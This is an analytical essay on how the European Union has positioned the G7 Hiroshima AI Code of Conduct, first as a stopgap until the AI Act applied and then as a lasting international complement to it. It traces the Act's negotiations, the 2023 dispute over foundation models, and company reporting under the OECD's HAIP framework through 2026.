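# The European Union's stance on the G7 Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct alongside its AI Act

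## What the EU welcomed in October 2023

On 30 October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies in which the European Union also takes part, issued its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. This voluntary code lists eleven actions for developers of the most capable AI systems. At the time, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its binding law on AI. EU officials supported both texts, but some presented the code as a stopgap until the law applied, while others saw it as a lasting international complement to the law.

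### How the code came about

The seven countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU never holds the rotating presidency, but it has taken part in the summits since the 1970s because its member states have given it powers, such as those over trade, that French, German or Italian leaders cannot exercise alone. Those powers now include setting rules for selling AI products across the single market.

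Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process at the May summit in Hiroshima, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023). The leaders told their ministers to set up talks on generative AI before the end of the year. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a chronology from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the possible themes: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. On 31 May 2023, at a ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first announced that it would work on a code of conduct, according to its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). It then pursued the idea with its G7 partners.

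On 7 September 2023 the G7's digital ministers published a draft list of ten principles and said the final version would be the basis for a code for developers. They called this code one of the most urgent priorities for global society. They also agreed that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or a mix of the two. The EU and the more hands-off governments could hardly have backed the same text without that flexibility. The ministers left copyright and data protection for further work, and the final list of eleven Guiding Principles adds an item on those subjects.

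The public had a week to comment on the draft principles. The Commission opened a survey on 13 October to define the EU's position within the G7, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* reported. Moody's, in *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023), relayed the caveat that the principles had no impact on the AI Act proposal or the negotiations over it. The G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and the code together ten days after the survey closed.

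### The eleven actions

Each principle became a heading in the code, with practical detail underneath. Risk assessment and testing take up the most space. The G7 wants developers to look for risks throughout a system's life and to test at several points, especially before release, using their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak spots. The listed risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and a chain of events that could affect an entire city. With each significant new release, developers should publish a report on their test results and the system's limits. They should also disclose how they manage risk.

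After release, developers should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties. They should tell other companies, governments and researchers what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They should also guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, including by insiders. The G7 asks for watermarks or similar techniques, where these are technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated material. These labels should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

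The action on data covers the quality of training data, privacy and copyright, but gives little detail. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb remarked in *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) that it does not specify exactly how firms should comply. The remaining actions concern safety research, international technical standards, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change, health and education.

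The code is not binding. It relies on words such as "should", "encourage" and "where appropriate", and it provides for no sanctions or supervisor, though the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools later. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, had already objected on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that people harmed by AI systems would have no regulator to complain to and no court to go to. That is a fair description of the code alone, but a less fair one of Europe in 2023, where the EU's data protection law and other statutes already applied to parts of what such systems do.

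In the code, the G7 accepts that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", so the EU could legislate on the same subjects without departing from the code. The G7 also asks developers to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This wording suggests that the code is temporary, although the G7 sets no expiry date and describes it as a living document, to be reviewed and updated as the technology changes.

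### The AI Act on that day and afterwards

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as sifting job applications or scoring credit, and leaves most other uses alone. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in late 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The three institutions then had to negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues.

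The 2021 proposal contained nothing on models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In 2023 these were usually called foundation models, and the Act now calls them general-purpose AI models. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), Parliament wanted duties for all such models, but at the trilogue of 24 October the negotiators moved towards tiers, with stricter duties for only the most powerful. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) describes where the talks stood two days later. The negotiators had agreed wording on when a system escapes the high-risk class, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They reportedly also agreed that a new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise "high-impact" models, but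 they had no criterion for identifying them. They had not settled police use of facial recognition either. The next round was due on 6 December, and it looked possible that the talks would run into 2024.

When the G7 leaders published their code, EU negotiators had a general approach to the part of the AI Act covering the same developers, but no agreed text. They nearly lost that approach too, after resistance broke out in a Council working group on 9 November. France, Germany and Italy backed self-regulation through a code of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council and Parliament nevertheless announced a provisional deal on 9 December that included duties for these models.

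The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules, through the AI Office, on 2 August 2026. Developers of these models therefore had no duties under the Act for the first 21 months after the G7 code was issued, and faced no enforcement by the Commission for the first 33 months.

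Shortly before that last date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems, such as systems used in employment and education, were due to apply six days later, but the omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) treats this as the most significant change in the law. Other high-risk deadlines moved to 2028. The text that Parliament adopted in June, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that the technical standards and the national bodies that should oversee compliance were late. The omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images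 or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026.

The duties for general-purpose AI models stayed on schedule. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, lists them among the obligations that the omnibus did not defer. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, told its members that the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement had applied since 2 August 2026, and warned them against reading the omnibus as a general slowdown. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The postponement therefore does not extend the G7 code's role as a substitute for missing law, because the code mainly addresses model developers, and their part of the Act already applies.

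### What the Commission claimed

In a short statement on 30 October 2023, the Commission said that the G7 texts "will complement, at international level" the binding rules then under negotiation. This wording was probably not new, since the law firm Covington (2023) had used nearly the same words about the survey of 13 October, before the code was final.

The most informative phrase is "at international level". The AI Act covers systems that companies place on the EU market, while the G7 code addresses developers anywhere, so the code could reach developers the Act did not cover. On this reading, "complement" refers to territory. The verb's tense also hints at timing, since a code can only complement rules that exist, and the Act's rules did not yet exist in October 2023. But a verb in a press release is weak evidence of a policy, and the Commission never said how long the arrangement should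 last. Nor did it say whether the code would still matter to a company once the Act applied to it, or whether following the code would help show compliance with the Act. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers, writing two days later, also could not tell how the code would supplement binding rules in practice.

The Commission added that the G7 commitments were "consistent with" the AI Act, which was still a draft. Consistency is a modest standard, because a voluntary text that each jurisdiction can implement in its own way will rarely contradict a statute.

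Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had endorsed the G7 leaders' statement for the EU, called the Union "already a regulatory frontrunner with the AI Act". This was a reasonable description of the race to legislate. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post that October also put the EU at the forefront, with Japan and the United States taking a more hands-off approach. But the EU had not yet enacted the AI Act. Even after the December deal on the Act, another Reuters report, *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, described the EU as only moving toward becoming the first major power to enact an AI law. The United States was also acting, as President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day von der Leyen spoke.

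She also described the G7 texts as "reflecting EU values to promote trustworthy AI". The code does ask developers to respect the rule of law, human rights, non-discrimination and democracy, and to scale their efforts to the risk, as the AI Act does. But none of these principles is unique to the EU. The G7 leaders spoke of shared principles, and the code builds on AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that the code aligns closely with existing policies across the G7 members. Inflection AI, a US developer, traced the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* to the voluntary commitments that American companies had made at the White House in July 2023. EU negotiators helped write the code, but it gives citizens no enforceable rights, and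 for those the Commission pointed to the AI Act.

### A code without signatures

Von der Leyen ended by calling on developers to "sign and implement this Code of Conduct as soon as possible", and the Commission promised that the first signatories would follow "in the near future". The G7's language was looser. Its *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) asked developers to "commit to the application" of the code, and the code refers to organisations that may "endorse" it. Neither document contains a form to sign, a deadline or an office to receive signatures. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported the same day that governments were still trying to persuade companies and had released no list.

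On the day the code was published, Inflection AI posted a statement that listed all eleven actions and declared its support for each. It said that a group of leading AI companies was doing the same, but did not name them. On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers welcomed the organisations that had "already given statements to support" the code, without naming or counting them, and announced plans for a website that would list those committing to it.

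By May 2024 more than 49 countries and regions had joined a Friends Group supporting the process, but the list of organisations was to follow only "after 2024", according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. *News & Updates*, the official site's log from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, runs to April 2025 and records new member countries, but has no entry announcing signatories. There seems never to have been a procedure for signing in the sense that von der Leyen's appeal implied. Companies could declare support publicly and, from 7 February 2025, answer the HAIP reporting framework, a questionnaire on how they apply the code, and have the OECD publish their replies.

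## The G7 code as a stopgap until binding rules applied

Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, wanted the EU and the United States to push the industry into a voluntary code within months, because she expected the AI Act to take effect in two and a half to three years at best. Reuters' *‘We need to act now’* quotes her telling reporters that this was "obviously way too late" on 31 May 2023 in Luleå, Sweden, where the EU-US Trade and Technology Council was meeting.

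Vestager reasoned that legislation was moving too slowly for generative AI. The technology was changing by the month, while the Commission's bill had already spent two years with Parliament and the Council. A voluntary code needs no vote in either. She also thought democracies should show citizens that they can deliver, through legislation but also by "bridging the now and the legislative impact", as NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) quotes her. The strongest form of the stopgap argument is that a voluntary code only has to be better than nothing until a law applies, even if it is not as good as a law.

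Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken made the point more generally, saying there was almost always a gap between when a technology affects people and when governments work out how to regulate it. But the US had no counterpart to the AI Act on the way, so its gap had no obvious end.

### From Luleå to the G7

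Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reported that Vestager promised a draft within weeks, with industry input, and hoped companies could commit to a final text "very, very soon". She insisted on specifics instead of general statements. The subjects included risk audits and transparency, according to Covington's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023), and the EU and US planned to present the finished code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal. Vestager also hoped to include countries outside the G7, such as India and Indonesia.

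Within days, the Luleå plan had begun to merge with the Hiroshima AI Process. On 5 June Vestager told journalists in Brussels that the aim was a global code by the end of the year, preferably ahead of the G7's own timetable. *EU, US push for ‘global AI code of conduct’ by year-end* (Newman, 2023) quotes her as having "a lot of faith in the AI Act" but expecting it to have legislative effects only in 2026. The UN-backed partnership eTrade for all later wrote that the G7's September decision to draw up a code mirrored the Commission's approach of voluntary guardrails ahead of a law. That makes the Luleå plan a precursor of the code, though it does not show which of the code's eleven actions came from the EU. The code met the G7's year-end deadline but took five months instead of Vestager's "weeks".

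The Commission also had a second stopgap. In May, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, had announced an AI Pact under which companies would voluntarily follow the AI Act's provisions before they had to. Asked whether commissioners were competing over AI, Vestager replied that competition was good. The pact was more clearly a stopgap than the G7 code, because it would bring the Act's own rules forward and have no purpose once they applied. The G7 code was a separate text with other authors, and nothing in the Act's timetable would automatically end it.

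On 5 June she also said that the talks on the code would inform the negotiations on the Act. But in October the Commission told the public that the G7 principles had no impact on those negotiations, a claim that was hard to sustain by November.

### Jourová's bridge

Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, described the code as an interim measure at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 9 October 2023. Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, paraphrased her as saying that a code was a strong basis for safety and would act as a bridge until regulation was in place.

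In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *IGF 2023* (2023), Jourová describes the code as "acting as a bridge until regulation is in place". The forum warns that the transcript comes from captions that may contain errors and is not an authoritative record, but the wording closely matches Reuters' paraphrase, so it is fairly reliable. In her next sentence, which Reuters left out, Jourová said the EU was finalising its AI Act, "which will ensure principles will have legal force".

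Jourová went further than Vestager, who had spoken of covering a gap, by suggesting that the eventual law would turn the same principles into duties. This gave the G7 text too much credit. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the G7 had any principles, and the Act does not require anyone to direct AI development towards climate change or global health, which is one of those principles. But her forecast turned out roughly right on risk assessment, documentation and security for the most powerful models.

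Prime Minister Kishida, the host of the process, had spoken at the forum that morning. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions of his session, he too called the code urgent, but he described it differently from the Commission, as a step towards international rules, and mentioned no law that would take over from it.

Jourová and Japan's communications minister, Junji Suzuki, also launched the consultation on the draft during the trip. When the Commission opened its own survey four days later, its announcement described the code as complementing the Act at a global level and no longer as a bridge to binding rules. The text is preserved in EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. Breton also reversed the order of influence, saying he was pleased that the Act's key principles were inspiring international approaches.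 The Commission seems to have seen no need to choose between these accounts.

The survey included a question about who should monitor compliance. A reply from the consultancy EY (2023) lists the options as an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment or no monitoring. EY wanted self-assessment combined with outside checks, and independent verification for some high-risk and "frontier" cases. Shrishak, for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wanted national and international monitoring bodies that would publish regular reports. The G7 leaders issued the code without a monitoring system. A temporary code needs such a system sooner than a permanent one does, because the period the code is meant to cover could end before monitoring begins.

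### The French, German and Italian paper

Less than three weeks later, during the dispute over foundation models, three of the governments behind the G7 code proposed a much larger role for it. On 5 November the Spanish government, which chaired the Council, had circulated a draft with two levels of duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), all providers would have had to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

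France, Germany and Italy rejected this. On 18 November they circulated a two-page "non-paper" (an informal discussion document) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, and proposed to rely "in the meantime on mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the G7 principles and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI systems outside the high-risk class.

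The mandatory part of the self-regulation was publishing a model card, a document that describes a model for the people who will use it or build on it. Developers would have to publish one for every foundation model, explaining how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments gave examples from industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

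No sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, a sanction system "could then be set up" if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem. The governments wanted an analysis and an impact assessment before that step. In EU practice an impact assessment usually precedes a legislative proposal, so fines might have been years away.

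The two proposals differ in what would follow the code, although "in the meantime" resembles Vestager's wording. Her code would apply until a law already under negotiation took effect. The three governments wanted to remove the rules for foundation models from that law, so their code would have led to a review and perhaps, eventually, to penalties. They also made little of the G7 code binding. A model card corresponds mainly to the action on public reporting, so most of the other actions, including protecting model weights and sharing information about incidents, would have stayed voluntary.

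### Does the risk lie in the use?

The governments justified their position by arguing that the inherent risks of AI come from its uses and not from "the technology itself". They argued that the Act should therefore regulate a system that sorts job applicants, for example, but not the model underneath it.

Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral had made the same argument two days earlier, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate C, a programming language that can be used to write it. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, also objected in its statement *AI Act* that the proposed criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to the risk a finished system would pose.

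The technical complaint was the better one. In 2023 methods for testing models for dangerous abilities were young, and the computing power used in training, which the Commission wanted to use as a first measure of systemic risk, is a crude proxy. The analogy with C is weaker, because a capable model might supply the malware's design, which a programming language does not. The G7 code, which the three governments had endorsed on 30 October, also recommends that developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons or copy itself. Those are properties of a model before anyone has built an application on it. A government can consistently want such tests and oppose making them compulsory, but it is harder to reconcile wanting them with the view that the technology carries no inherent risk.

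The three governments' approach would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it (Fortune, 2023). Jascha Bareis, writing in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), objected that this would move the costs of compliance and liability from the largest developers to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models. Those firms did not train the models and often lack information about how they were trained.

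Industrial policy was part of the motive. Fortune pointed to Germany's support for Aleph Alpha, a developer backed by SAP and Bosch, and to the lobbying for Mistral by its cofounder Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Both companies feared that regulation would hold them back against American and Chinese rivals, according to Taylor Wessing. The governments rejected a two-tier system even though the stricter tier would mostly have affected American companies. According to The Decoder, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big ones had to follow the code.

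### The replies

Parliament's negotiators did not object to a code, but they refused to accept one in place of law. In ANSA's *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023), Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, ruled out "light self-regulation" for the strongest models. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports that the negotiators would accept a code if basic duties accompanied it, such as giving technical information to companies further down the chain. For models with systemic risks, they also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity. On 15 November, before the paper circulated, Benifei had mentioned the option of leaving foundation models out of the text and covering them in later implementing acts, but he called delegation "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's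 *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The three governments needed only one ally to block statutory rules on foundation models in the Council. A blocking minority takes at least four governments, and these three already represented almost half of the EU's population. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that such rules would not win a qualified majority.

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) quotes Commissioner Breton's reply that Big Tech and Mistral "do not represent the public interest". The Commission's negotiators were more accommodating. On 19 November, the day after the paper circulated, they offered a compromise that kept two tiers of duties but softened them and added codes of practice to help companies comply.

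Civil society groups criticized the phrase "mandatory self-regulation". Open Future, which campaigns for open access to digital resources, called it an oxymoron. ANSA (2023) reported that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". Euronews (2023) covered an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz in which experts asked governments to do the regulating. Some businesses also disagreed with the three leaders. An opinion piece in Euronews (2023) noted that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted rules for foundation models, which fits Bareis's point about who would otherwise bear the costs.

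Bareis went too far in writing that the proposal had no external check and no sanctioning mechanism, since the governments had suggested a body that could check model cards and had left open the possibility of sanctions. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* used better evidence, the EU's own Code of Practice on Disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, left that code, and the Commission could not stop it. Developers could have left a voluntary code for AI models in the same way, and the most reluctant would have been the most likely to do so.

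### What the December agreement settled

The provisional deal of 9 December 2023 put binding duties for general-purpose AI models into the Act. The three governments had opposed such duties, but some provisions of the law are recognisably derived from their paper.

| | Three governments, 18 November 2023 | Commission compromise, 19 November 2023 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Model cards, mandatory within a system of self-regulation | Model cards, as a legal duty | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, with some exceptions for open-source models |
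| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Additional monitoring duties, with computing power as the first measure of systemic risk | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| Role of codes | Take the place of binding rules | Non-binding guidance on how to comply | A voluntary way to show compliance |
| Sanctions | None at first, possible after an observation period | Not mentioned | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

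The governments' most visible success was on the timing of sanctions, whether or not their paper caused it. The Commission had to wait a year after the rules for AI models applied before it could enforce them. This resembles the observation period the governments had asked for. A major difference is that the duties were already law during that year. Under the agreement, the G7 code could serve as a stopgap until binding rules applied, as Vestager had intended, but it would not replace them.

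### How well the code filled the gap

Vestager's forecast of two and a half to three years from 31 May 2023 was a good one. It put the start of binding rules between the end of November 2025 and the end of May 2026. The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about four months before the earliest date in that range, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect two months after the latest. The wait was long enough to justify her search for a stopgap.

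The G7 code was available for most of that time, the last 21 months before the AI Act's model duties applied. But speed was the code's whole justification, so availability alone is a weak test of it, and for much of the period outsiders had no systematic way to see whether companies were following it. Public reporting under the code opened only on 7 February 2025, more than 15 months after the G7 leaders issued it and less than six months before the model duties began.

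Companies may still have changed what they did, since a developer can test a model more carefully without telling anyone. But several developers had made similar promises at the White House before the code existed, and there is no common set of reports from this early period that could be used to separate the code's effect from what those companies would have done anyway.

The code's record as a stopgap looks better if the gap is taken to end with enforcement in August 2026. On that count, reporting was open for almost 18 of the 33 months. For the last 12 of those 18 months, however, developers already had legal duties under the Act, and the code was a stopgap only in the sense that the regulator could not yet impose fines.

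## The G7 code as a lasting complement to EU law

Once the AI Act applied, the G7 code was no longer needed as a stopgap. The remaining argument for the code is that developers can follow it where the Act does not apply, which the Commission hinted at in October 2023 with the words "complement, at international level". A developer that serves only customers in Seoul or Nairobi generally has no obligations to the AI Office, but it can still follow the code, and its government can support the code without first passing a law.

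Habuka and Socol de la Osa make the fullest case for this view in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In their view, companies may follow the code as good practice or write it into contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm. Governments may also build its content into their own laws. If several did so, a company could document its red-teaming once and use the same work for several regulators.

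This makes the code a bridge between legal systems, whereas Jourová meant a bridge in the sense of an interim measure. The argument becomes stronger as more countries legislate, because there are more systems to connect. But it depends on governments drafting their rules with the code in mind, and on the code being specific enough to make those rules more alike. For example, two regulators could both start from its advice to test models and still require different tests.

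The Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which started in May 2024 mostly with OECD members, had grown from 49 countries and regions to 66 by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. A separate Partners' Community for companies and other organisations grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 38. The process therefore appeals well beyond the G7, but joining requires very little of a government, so this growth is poor evidence that any member has changed its rules.

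### Three statements with Japan

The best official evidence that the EU wanted the code to last comes from the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council, a regular meeting of ministers and commissioners. When Commissioner Breton met his Japanese counterparts in Brussels on 30 April 2024, the EU already knew what its own law would contain, because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act the month before.

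In the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the second meeting* (2024), the EU and Japan agreed to share information about their organisations that supported the G7 code and to "encourage their commitment to this Code". They also promised to use the Hiroshima process as the basis for further work on interoperability between AI governance frameworks. As a modest first step, they would exchange information on their frameworks, naming two voluntary ones, the Commission's AI Pact, which was a stopgap, and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

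Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, represented the EU at the next meeting, in Tokyo on 12 May 2025. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025) commits in general terms to advancing the "outcomes" of the Hiroshima AI Process and expanding its outreach beyond the G7. The code is one of those outcomes, but the statement no longer names it or promises to encourage companies to commit to it. It also no longer mentions interoperability between AI frameworks, although the word still appears in the passages on data sharing and academic credentials. The omission of the code is odd because the OECD had published the first company reports under it only three weeks earlier, and they would have been an easy success to mention.

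The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), issued in Brussels on 5 May 2026, again includes companies. It commits both sides to seeking more support for the Hiroshima principles, and new members for the Friends Group, among governments and businesses, "including from the Global South". It again omits the code. A separate item notes that both the EU and Japan now have an AI Act and calls for closer cooperation to improve "mutual understanding" of their frameworks. That is a smaller ambition than interoperability, because regulators can understand each other's rules while a company still has to satisfy both sets separately. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), an advance copy sent to member states' delegations on 17 April, has the same passages, so the wording was in place more than two weeks before the statement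 was issued.

Governments cannot follow a code written for developers, so it makes sense to ask them to support the principles, which are also the code's headings. But the code contains the practical detail for companies, and the EU and Japan have not asked companies to commit to it in a joint statement since 2024. They have kept up their support for the process as a diplomatic network more than their support for the code.

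### How companies report

None of the three statements mentions the HAIP reporting framework. The framework began in March 2024, when the G7 asked for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, and the OECD opened the final version in February 2025.

To take part, an organisation must be based in an eligible jurisdiction and fill in an online questionnaire that follows the code's eleven actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the subjects include risk assessment, risk management, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the remaining steps. The organisation must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and repeat the exercise at least once a year. OECD staff check that the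 organisation is eligible, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they do not assess the answers. The OECD then publishes the full report online.

The OECD does not score participants. An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire appears under the "HAIP brand" with its name and logo, but the OECD says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the yearly deadline, ignores follow-up requests, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to its report. Its staff do not examine the substance of the reports, so they would probably depend on a journalist, a competitor or an employee to point out inaccuracies or contrary conduct.

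### Who has reported

The OECD published its first round on 22 April 2025, almost 18 months after von der Leyen urged developers to sign the code as soon as possible. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in Korea. Three of the 19 were based in the EU (KYP.ai and Data Privacy and AI in Germany, and MGOIT in Romania), and none of them was a leading developer of general-purpose AI models.

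Six more reports had appeared by the end of 2025, including one from Denmark, and CAIDP still counted 25 in May 2026. The OECD then launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May, during France's G7 presidency. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and better suited to small and medium-sized firms. The new version has different questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and "deployers", which use AI systems in their own work. It also takes account of AI agents. The OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including Mistral, the French developer whose interests had weighed heavily in the 2023 dispute.

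European participation has grown a great deal from a very low base. By 30 November 2026 the OECD list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, counting TELUS and TELUS Digital separately. The OECD had published 35 of these since 2 October, and 13 of those 35 came from the EU. Ten of the 13 were French, probably in part because France held the G7 presidency.

The G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but version 2.0 has expanded participation largely by welcoming other kinds of organisation. The newcomers include the Paris metro operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and the freelance marketplace Malt. Mistral had not reported by the end of November. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May had published a new report by then, and five of the original 19, including SoftBank, had not filed a second one.

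### An anonymous endorsement

*Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, an unsigned text on the Commission's online platform Futurium, recommends the framework to European companies as "a strategic complement to regulation" that "sits naturally alongside" the AI Act. It argues that the Act sets legal requirements, while a HAIP report lets a company show good governance beyond the minimum and compare itself with others. The text also assures companies that nobody will rank them or name and shame them.

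This text explains how the code and the Act fit together more clearly than any official account, but it cannot be treated as Commission policy. Futurium files it under community content and gives no author. The platform is open to outside contributors, and the European Commission's *Mobility, transport and automotive* channel there, for example, invites users to post opinions and papers. The text addresses the AI Alliance, a community of organisations interested in AI policy, and its writer may well belong to it. It shows how someone on a Commission platform promotes the framework to European companies.

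The paper does not claim that reporting would help a company prove compliance with the Act. In a disclaimer on its list, the OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company may still reuse work it did for one set of rules when it turns to the other, to the extent that the questions overlap.

### Is "complement" just diplomatic language?

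A sceptic can fairly say that officials call the code a "complement" to avoid telling Japan that its process has become unimportant. Forty-four organisations is a small number for a global scheme, and nobody checks what they write. CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community and welcomed the first reports, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It wanted governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

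The list of reports also weakens the argument about territory. The 44 organisations come from eleven countries. Only four are based outside the G7 countries and the EU: two in Korea, one in India and one in Israel. None are from Africa, Latin America or China. The best-known developers on the list, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offer their models in Europe, so the AI Act applies to them anyway. The Friends Group has taken the Hiroshima principles to governments that the Act does not bind, but hardly any companies from those countries have submitted reports.

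The better reply is that HAIP reports are public. Under the Act, a provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, but most of the technical documentation goes to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. The Act does not require the provider to explain publicly how it organises its risk management or handles incidents. A HAIP report does so in a common format, and researchers, customers and regulators in countries without an AI law can all read it. Analysts can also study the reports as a group, as the OECD did with the first ones in September 2025. It found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

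That finding is based on the companies' own descriptions of themselves, so it is better evidence of how they want to be seen than of what they do. Public descriptions still have some value even when no one verifies them before publication, because employees and customers can compare them with what they see. The framework complements the Act in this limited respect.

On 1 September 2026, the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider that supplies false information in response to a formal request, but the public does not automatically see the replies.

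### The search for an agreement in 2026

On the same day, at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the White House's Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December, Washington would press other members not to set up AI oversight bodies.

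Virkkunen played down the disagreement while she was there. She told Axios that the differences were "not so big when we look at it in practice", because Europe regulates in advance while American rules often come through the courts. She also pointed to hundreds of rules in US states. If she is right, a common code should be easier to sustain, since companies on both sides would face similar demands. But Stan's American example, a settlement in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, has little to do with testing an AI model before release.

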